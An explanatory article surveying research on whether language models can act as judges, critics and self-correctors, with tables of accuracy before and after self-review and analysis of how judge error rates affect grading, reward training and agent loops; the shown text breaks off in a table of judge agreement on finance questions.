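# Can language models judge, criticise and correct work in fields they do not know well?

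## What judging, criticising and self-correcting mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever passage it receives. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions this way. People also use language models to evaluate answers. A model judges when it grades another model's replies in a benchmark test, criticises when it looks for bugs in a program, and self-corrects when it rereads its own solution and changes it. The main attraction is cost. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes model grading as a cheap alternative to human graders that works at almost any scale. But people most want this help where nobody has an answer key, and there the model may well be bad at the task itself.

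A *judge* is a language model that scores an answer, or accepts or rejects it. Some judges return only a verdict. Others write out their reasoning first, grade from 1 to 10, or compare answers in pairs until one is left. Sometimes the judge also receives a *reference answer*, which is known to be right, and only has to decide whether the two answers agree, which is easier than judging without one.

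A *critic* is a language model that describes in writing what is wrong with a piece of work. A person, a judge or the model that wrote the work still has to decide what to do about the criticism. *Self-correction* means that a model revises its own answer. It is *intrinsic* when the model receives no outside information, such as test results, search results or a hint that the first answer was wrong.

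### Four abilities inside one act

Correcting an answer takes two skills, finding the mistake and repairing it, though most early work treated them as one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separated them. The researchers collected 2,186 worked solutions, all by Google's PaLM 2 model, to simple tasks such as putting a list of words in alphabetical order, and labelled the first wrong step in each solution that had one. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. The best of five language models, GPT-4, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) for only 53% of the solutions. When the researchers supplied the location, performance rose on all five kinds of task. Those models are old now, so the 53% is a poor guide to how current ones perform, but researchers still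 distinguish between finding mistakes and repairing them.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) further divides finding errors into detection and localisation, and treats correction separately. *Detection* means deciding whether a solution is right or wrong, *localisation* means naming the first wrong step, and *correction* means producing a new solution whose final answer is right. A model could be good at any one of these and poor at the others. For example, it might detect that a solution is wrong without being able to name the first wrong step.

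There is a fourth ability, easy to overlook because it looks like doing nothing: leaving correct work alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, build their whole account around it. They measure the share of right answers that are still right after the model reviews them (call it *keep*) and the share of wrong answers that the review turns into right ones (call it *fix*). Accuracy after the review is then

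accuracy after = accuracy before × keep + (1 − accuracy before) × fix.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 93.6% to 92.1% after self-correction. The model kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones. But it had started with almost fifteen times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

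### Measuring what a model knows

Researchers usually measure how well a model knows a field by its *solve rate*, the share of independent attempts at a task that it gets right. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem from each of 15 models and averaged the share of correct answers over all the problems in a set. They then used the same 15 models as judges, so they also knew each judge's *prior competence*, meaning how often it solves the problems itself.

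An average solve rate doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across problems. A model that averages 50% might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, or it might solve each problem on half its attempts. When judging answers, the first model would be assessing work on many problems it can never solve, while the second would have some ability on every problem.

Measuring a solve rate also requires known answers, so much of the evidence comes from material such as mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, where experimenters have the answers and withhold them from the judge. In a field without known answers, experimenters can only guess the solve rate from neighbouring fields.

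### A judge as a classifier

A judge that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways, just as a medical test can. Two rates describe it completely enough for most purposes. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (The vocabulary in the literature varies: Lee and colleagues write of sensitivity, which is the TPR, and specificity, which is 1 − FPR. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, count a *failed* answer as the positive case, so their TPR is a rate of catching failures.)

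Neither the TPR nor the FPR is enough on its own to assess a judge, because a judge that accepts everything has a perfect TPR of 1 but also an FPR of 1. A verdict is informative only when the TPR is higher than the FPR, and the difference can be small. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 79% of wrong answers in one test, and the paper's error rates imply that it accepted about 88% of correct ones, so its verdicts were only slightly better than chance. Asking it many times and taking the majority verdict would not fix this, because if a judge usually accepts a wrong answer, the majority verdict will nearly always be to accept it.

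Now suppose the judge accepts an answer. How likely is the answer to be correct? That depends on the judge's two rates and also on how many correct answers there were to begin with. Let *p* be the share of candidate answers that are correct. A candidate is correct *and* accepted with probability p·TPR. It is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. Together these make up everything the judge accepts, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is

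p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to see with whole numbers. Suppose a fairly decent judge, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, sees 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct (p = 0.6). It accepts 480 of the correct answers and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 86% of the 560 accepted answers are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct (p = 0.1), the same judge accepts 80 of the correct answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only about 31% of the accepted answers are correct. The share falls, even though the judge is as good as before, because many more of the answers it sees are wrong.

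| Share of candidates correct (p) | Share the judge accepts | Correct among accepted | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 97% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 31% | 3% |

As the right-hand column shows, when 90% of the answers are correct, an answer that this judge rejects is still more likely to be right than wrong. A model that rewrites everything its judge rejects will therefore mostly be rewriting correct answers. When only 10% are correct (p = 0.1), rejected answers are nearly always wrong, but the judge's acceptances are unreliable.

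To give 86% reliability in the weak field, a judge with a TPR of 0.8 would need an FPR of about 0.015. It could pass only one or two of every hundred wrong answers, whereas the judge in the example passes twenty.

*p* is the solve rate of the model that wrote the answers, whereas prior competence is the judge's. When a model judges its own work, these are the same number. A low solve rate then means more of the answers are wrong, as in the table, and it may also make the judge's own rates worse. The table holds those rates fixed, which is probably too optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise fewer of the correct answers as problems get harder.

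A judge can still improve answers in a field where the model is weak. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the *generation-verification gap* as the accuracy a model gains when its answers are filtered or reweighted using its own checking. If every question had the same *p*, the judge in the example would raise accuracy from 60% to 86% in the first case and from 10% to 31% in the second, which are fairly similar gains of 26 and 21 points. The paper also uses a relative version, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. By that measure, the judge achieves 64% of the possible improvement in the first case and 23% in the second. Either result may satisfy someone who wants better answers, but only the first should satisfy someone who needs to rely on an accepted answer.

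### Two intuitions that pull apart

A model may be able to judge well what it does badly, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A person may need an hour to fill in a hard sudoku, but anyone can check a completed grid by reading through its rows, columns and boxes. Zhou and colleagues call this verification asymmetry, and Song and colleagues cite the same intuition as their reason for letting models label their own output. If checking were always much easier, a model with a low solve rate could still have a high TPR and a low FPR, and its weakness at solving would matter little.

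But a sudoku solution is unusually easy to check, because the rules take a sentence to state and everything the checker needs is on the page. When an answer gives the year of a treaty or the safe dose of a drug, nothing in it shows whether it is right. A checker that lacks the fact can only assess how plausible the answer looks: whether it has the right form, reads fluently and avoids contradicting itself. Plausibility helps a checker catch clumsy wrong answers, but it is a poor guide to more convincing ones. Zhou and colleagues describe wrong solutions by stronger models that follow coherently from one early slip and that judges then accept. They also found judges solving a problem themselves and comparing the candidate solution with their own. A judge that works this way gets little of the advantage that checking has over solving in a sudoku.

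### Three uses of a verdict

What an error costs depends on what happens after the verdict.

The simplest use is a single grade. A researcher has a judge mark a thousand answers and reports the share it accepts as the accuracy of the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that this figure is biased unless the judge is perfect, usually too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The example judge would report 26% for a model whose true accuracy is 10%, and 56% for one at 60%, so a difference of 50 points shrinks to 30. The remedy is pleasantly simple if one knows the judge's rates:

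true accuracy = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the weak model this gives (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10, which is the correct accuracy. In practice the rates have to be estimated from a sample that humans have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a very large test set, about 200 labels are enough to estimate the accuracy with an interval 10 percentage points wide. The correction applies only to the average and cannot identify which of the accepted answers were wrong.

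A verdict can also serve as a *reward*, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. The model produces several answers to a question, some procedure scores each one, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights (the many internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many questions. The model doesn't need to see a correct worked answer, but it must sometimes produce good answers, and the scoring must identify them. Scoring is easy with an answer key, but if there isn't one, a judge can score the answers, and that judge can be the model being trained.

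Song and colleagues define that last case mathematically. The new model is trained to maximise its average score from the old model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the old model. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A cruder variant trains only on answers above some score. Either way, training favours a wrong answer that the judge accepts as much as a right one. A researcher can correct a single grade for the judge's errors afterwards, but here training builds those errors into the weights, so they affect the model's later work.

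The remaining use leaves the weights unchanged. In an *agent loop*, a model repeatedly acts, observes the result and decides what to do next. For example, it edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and edits again. A verdict inside the loop determines whether the model stops, tries again or goes back. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly minimal loop. The model writes a solution one step at a time and then judges it. If the model accepts the solution, the loop ends. If the model rejects it, the model names the first wrong step, the system deletes everything from that step on, and the model continues from what remains.

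Here a false acceptance ends the work with a wrong answer, whereas a false rejection reopens a correct one. With a single self-check per round, the models in these experiments flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and left 66.9% of correct ones alone, which in the terms above is an FPR of about 0.32 and a TPR of about 0.67. Before the researchers added a safeguard, the loop changed 10.9% of initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of initially wrong answers.

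## Models reviewing their own answers without outside help

In 2022 there were good reasons to think that language models could tell when they were right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer a question and then asked them whether that answer was true. They used the probability a model gave to the word "True" as its confidence. When confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers that get a score of 70% are correct. The larger models came fairly close to this on a varied set of tasks. The models judged better still when they could see several of their own answers before rating one.

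The same team trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would know the answer. These predictions partly carried over to kinds of question not in the training, but the percentages became unreliable there. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a recent and extreme example. Six models had to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, where random guessing would get 33%, and stated an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and stated an average of 67%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. Lee used only three texts, picked because the youngest writer sounds the most formal, so the study can't show how common this is. A percentage that a model writes out is also a different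 measure from the probability of the word "True".

To correct its own work, a model has to both judge it and act on that judgement. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had a single model write an answer, then repeatedly comment on it and use the comments to revise it, without further training. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to mathematics, they reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over the model's first attempts.

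### Review with and without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models make such gains on reasoning problems without outside help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review. One version of the review instruction was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The researchers allowed up to two rounds of review.

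The three tests were GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics word problems; CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations; and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require the model to combine several facts from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question. The other models answered a sample of 200 questions from each of the first two tests, so one question is worth half a percentage point in their scores on those tests.

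| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
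| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The last column uses a rule from two earlier studies, Kim and colleagues' *Language Models Can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) and Shinn and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023), which reported large gains from self-correction on these tests. In both studies, the model stopped once its answer was correct and tried again if it was wrong, so it never had the chance to change a right answer and accuracy could not fall. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a model that started at 75.8% and guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would reach about 88% in two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, which is hardly better. Huang and colleagues also point out that someone who already has the answers has little reason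 to ask the model.

The harm a review does depends a good deal on how the instruction is worded. An instruction to find problems implies that there are some, which may largely explain GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant. The researchers tried more neutral instructions on GPT-4 Turbo. The best of them asked the model to verify its answer and explain. After two rounds, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a difference of one question in each sample. The 2023 result is therefore stronger evidence that review didn't help than that it hurts.

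Prompt wording also accounts for one of the gains in *Self-Refine*. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and the score was the share of those words that appeared. The first instruction didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, whereas the feedback step identified the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement into the first instruction, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

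One round of review takes three calls to the model, so it is worth doing only if it is more accurate than taking the most common of three independent answers. In a separate experiment with an older version of GPT-3.5, that method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### Puzzles that a short program can check

Some problems seem ideal for self-review because a simple rule determines whether an answer is right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 three kinds of such problems in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. In graph colouring, the model colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In the Game of 24, it combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In block stacking, it plans moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A short program can check answers to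 all three without error.

The researchers compared a loop in which GPT-4 criticised its own answers with one in which a program checked them exactly. They reported that performance collapsed with self-criticism and rose substantially with the program. Most of the benefit remained when the program only prompted the model to try again after a wrong answer, so detailed explanations of the faults contributed little. The model was mostly getting repeated guesses, and the program stopped it when one was right, much as the answer key had in the earlier studies.

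These results weaken the argument, illustrated by the sudoku, that checking is easier than solving. For graph colouring, there is a quick way to check an answer (go through the links one by one and compare the two ends), while nobody knows a way to find one that is quick on every network. But a language model asked for a verdict may not carry out the checking procedure. It can skip links, misread a colour, or give the verdict that usually follows similar-looking answers. Stechly and colleagues argue that the comparison between checking and solving is irrelevant to language models, because what the models do is closer to approximate retrieval than to running a procedure. That is probably too strong, given how later models perform on a similar puzzle (below). Their experiments do show that GPT-4 can be unable to perform a check even when an easy procedure for it exists.

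### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at locating mistakes but corrected them more successfully when given the location. They attribute failed reviews mainly to the difficulty of finding the mistake. Samanta and colleagues consider the improvement unsurprising, because a model that restarts from the last correct step needs only the ability it used to write the original solution.

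They also found that models locate their mistakes better in numbered steps than in continuous text. They gave models solutions known to be wrong, either in the numbered steps of their own loop or as continuous text, where the model had to quote the faulty passage. They then deleted everything from the point the model named. What remained was free of errors in 60–80% of cases with numbered steps, against 30–45% with continuous text. Restarting from an error-free beginning was two to four times as likely to lead to a right answer. Three stronger models judged whether the remaining text was free of errors, but they agreed unanimously on the first wrong step only 51% of the time, so the comparison between formats is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

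Models also struggle to correct their wrong answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models which of their answers to a four-option test were wrong, but not what the right answers were. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, and GPT-4o 33.4%, which is no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%. Most of what those two gained from being told which answers were wrong came from leaving their right answers unchanged.

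Li tested a more realistic kind of hint, in which the model itself identified the faulty step and then used that location when revising. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without the hint and 15.5% with it, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that hints hurt every model, but the paper's figures show that DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of 30 errors without the hint and 8 with it. The model may well identify the wrong step and then revise the wrong part of its answer.

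### When a review breaks even

Whether a review helps overall depends on how much there is to spoil. Write *a* for the accuracy before the review, *f* for the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and *s* for the share of right answers that it spoils (1 − keep). The formula from Yang and colleagues then becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·s.

This is positive when (1 − a)·f is larger than a·s. Dividing both sides by s and by (1 − a) gives the break-even condition:

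f / s > a / (1 − a).

At a = 0.8 the right-hand side is 4, so the model must fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At a = 0.95 the factor is 19. At a = 0.1 it is 0.11, so a review can spoil right answers at nearly nine times the rate at which it fixes wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy. The condition explains why GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy in the test by Yang and colleagues. It fixed wrong answers at about 7.5 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, but a model that starts at 93.6% accuracy needs a ratio of 14.6 to break even.

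Suppose the model ignores its first answer and answers the question again in the same way. On average it will score *a* again, so its f/s must equal a/(1 − a). A review that leaves the score unchanged has therefore done no better than a fresh attempt. If a review raises the score, the model may have made good use of its first answer, or it may just have reasoned for longer the second time.

### Evidence from 2026 that review adds little

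Tao and colleagues made that comparison directly, and gave people the same tasks. In the four-option test, models and people chose which of four lines of reasoning led to a given answer to a mathematics question. In two others, they answered questions about the order of events in a passage and gave a film review's rating on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model took the tests ten times with its earlier answer shown and ten times without it.

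On the two tests with definite answers, eight of the ten comparisons showed no statistically significant difference between reviewing and answering from scratch. Both exceptions involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did worse after review on the mathematics test (80.9% against 82.9%) and better on the test about the order of events (54.8% against 53.0%). On the film ratings, review made all five models significantly less accurate.

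The human annotators, who were not experts, improved on all three tests. On the mathematics test they started level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 83.0% on average, and rose to 88.0%, so a second look could help on these questions. The paper's explanation for the models' results is that a model's earlier answer contains no new information about the right one. That explanation must be incomplete, because people improved under the same rules and a mathematics question already contains everything needed to solve it. More work on the same question can help even without new information.

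The set-up probably encouraged changes, because the prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the loss shrank but did not disappear.

On the mathematics test, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to tell which were wrong. Accuracy barely moved because changing a right answer on a multiple-choice question always spoils it, while changing a wrong one fixes it only some of the time. If a model changes wrong answers *r* times as often as right ones, and a share *g* of the changes to wrong answers give the right one, then f/s = r·g. Mistral Large started at 75%, so it needed f/s above 3 to improve. If its changes succeeded as rarely as when it knew its answer was wrong (17.1%),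 it would have to change wrong answers about 17.5 times as often as right ones to break even.

Repeating the review can make a model's judgements worse. Samanta and colleagues ran their loop with the models judging their own solutions, and grouped the results by how many corrections a model made before it accepted a solution. As the number of corrections rose, the models flagged more of the wrong solutions, but the share of right solutions they accepted fell sharply. Part of this drop is probably a selection effect, because right solutions that the model recognises leave the loop early, so later rounds contain more of those it fails to recognise.

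Asking for nine verdicts per round instead of one didn't solve the problem. When a single negative verdict was enough to reopen a solution, the models flagged 94.6% of wrong solutions but accepted only 30.9% of right ones, and the loop made 21.4% of initially right answers wrong while correcting 8.1% of wrong ones. When all nine verdicts had to be negative, it made 6.0% of right answers wrong and corrected 3.5% of wrong ones. By the break-even condition, the loop raises accuracy only if the model's first answers are right less than 27% of the time under the first rule, or 37% under the second.

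When the loop ran out of rounds, 77.4% of the initially correct answers had become wrong. When the model rejected a solution but couldn't name a wrong step, the figure was 51.3%. The researchers changed the system to return its first answer in both situations, and it then gained slightly at nearly every round.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 29 models with publicly available weights. The models answered maths word problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Accepting every revision the models made to their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also tried five review instructions on 11 models, using BoolQ. All five lowered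 average accuracy, including those that pushed the model to change its answer. The neutral instruction lowered it least.

Some of the gains in this survey may come from a second pass making up for a bad set-up in the first. The largest gain on GSM8K was Llama 3.1 8B's, from 17.4% to 43.0%. GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% on the same problems three years earlier, so Llama's first score seems more likely to reflect unfinished working or answers misread by the scoring program than an inability to do the sums. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, and at least one model in the survey had only 256 tokens (fragments of words) for its answer.

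Since review helps on some questions and hurts on others, Zhang also trained small programs to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't establish in every case that the programs were tested on fresh questions. Training the programs also requires questions with known answers, which an unfamiliar field lacks.

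### Gains where answers are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks on which review should work. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "x1 is true or x7 is false", and the solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. One of their examples has 19 variables and 40 conditions. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking it takes only one pass down the list.

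All five models improved on the 234 SAT puzzles after reviewing their answers. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 did not benefit from similarly simple checks. The puzzles and instructions were different, and the review prompt here set out the check one condition at a time, but newer models evidently can carry out a simple check and use the result.

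The paper finds a similar pattern across the 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average gain from review tended to be larger on the kinds of task that two other language models rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Review raised scores by 12.7 points on calculations with times and dates, and lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations.

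That comparison has the same flaw Huang and colleagues found in *Self-Refine*. For the free-form questions in this collection, the first prompt instructed the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", whereas the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning the model could have done at the start. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which the raters considered fairly hard to check but thought needed more reasoning than any other task. The study also has no comparison with a majority vote over several answers.

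Its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, come closest to showing how a model performs in a field it doesn't know. Here the first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning. The four weaker models scored between 9.5% and 16.5% before the review and between 12.5% and 23.5% after it, and the gain was statistically significant for two of them. But during the review each model changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this to 77% of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, because it had started with so many wrong answers that correcting a small share of them outweighed the loss.

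The table applies the break-even condition to these and earlier cases. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and test | Right at first (a) | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoiled (s) | f/s | Needed to break even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, school mathematics (Yang and colleagues) | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | −1.5 |
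| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K (Zhang) | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation 14B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation 7B, Corr2Cause (Zhang) | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 12.0 | 2.0 | +11.2 |
| Mistral Large, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 34.6% | 49.7% | 6.1% | 8.2 | 0.5 | +30.3 |
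| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% | 12.4% | 77.3% | 0.16 | 0.12 | +2.5 |

The two models with the lowest starting scores both improved, but for different reasons. Mistral Large could tell its correct SAT solutions from its incorrect ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly couldn't do that on the expert questions, and more than six in seven of its answers were still wrong after it reviewed them.

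### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to correct?

Strong models have more right answers to spoil, so they need a higher f/s to gain anything. Li proposes that the errors they still make are also deeper, and so harder to correct. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94.0% right and, when asked to check its work, corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku got 70.4% right and corrected 29.1%. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, whereas DeepSeek-Chat's more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it.

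The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected five of them (16.7%), so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors. Li gave them only wrong solutions to review, so the experiment can't show how many correct solutions they would have made wrong. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of the errors, but it might have flagged many correct solutions too.

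Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more accurate models fix more of their own errors. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate of the five models and also repaired the largest share of its errors once they had been identified. Stav and colleagues tested five models on the free-form questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate, but it fixed about 9% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of the five.

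### How far reasoning models have changed the result

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out their working at length before they answer. These reasoning models often check and revise as they go, so they may have done much of a review before anyone asks for one. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models.

For such models, the harm that Huang and colleagues found is now mostly very small. GPT-4 lost between 4 and 6.5 points on GSM8K in 2023. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% to 95.3% on the mathematics test, which was no better than answering afresh. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 31 right ones to wrong, although about half of its first attempts had reached a length limit on their working.

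The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models in the table also improved, by 6.5 and 11.2 points, with f/s well above the level needed to improve. A 32B version rose from 87.2% to 90.3% on GSM8K. On BoolQ, though, an 8B version fell from 85.4% to 83.6% and a 70B version did not change. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore too sweeping for current models, which can correct their own reasoning when the problem contains what they need to check it. Trained proof checkers and feedback from tools extend this ability.

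Self-review has improved less on questions that are difficult partly because the model lacks knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, answered 34.2% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly at first and 35.4% after reviewing its answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. It corrected wrong answers to 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, which was more than a quarter of those it had first answered correctly.

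## Judges grading answers they could not have given

Grading another model's answer may be easier than reviewing one's own. The other model's answer may contain information the judge lacks, and the judge only has to accept or reject it. An experimenter can test whether these advantages make up for being unable to answer the question by having one model answer a set of questions and also grade other models' answers to them. If grading well depends on being able to answer correctly, the model will grade worse on the questions it got wrong.

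### Finance questions with and without a reference answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *No Free Labels*. They worked with business and finance experts to write BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations. In one conversation, the first question is how an accounting standard treats short leases, and the second is how a particular telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to write, and an expert wrote a full worked answer to it. They also added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models.

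Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response with the expert's answer in front of them, and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. GPT-4o, the best of the six on the finance questions, got 68% of them right, and the weakest got 35%. The analysts sometimes couldn't settle on a mark. In the labels released with *No Free Labels*, one of GPT-4o's replies in a conversation about the risk of a two-stock portfolio received the marks "Incorrect", "Not sure" and "Not sure". The researchers dropped such cases, about 13% of the total, so the results cover only responses that the analysts could agree on.

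Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, a judge marked a single response as right or wrong. In the other, it saw a right and a wrong response to the same question and chose between them. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky guesses:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

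A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. When a judge chooses between two responses, guessing is right half the time, so a kappa of 0.78 means that the judge chose correctly in about 89% of pairs.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | Pairs, no reference | Pairs, own answer as reference | Pairs, expert's answer | Single, no reference | Single, own answer as reference | Single, expert's answer |
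|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
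| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
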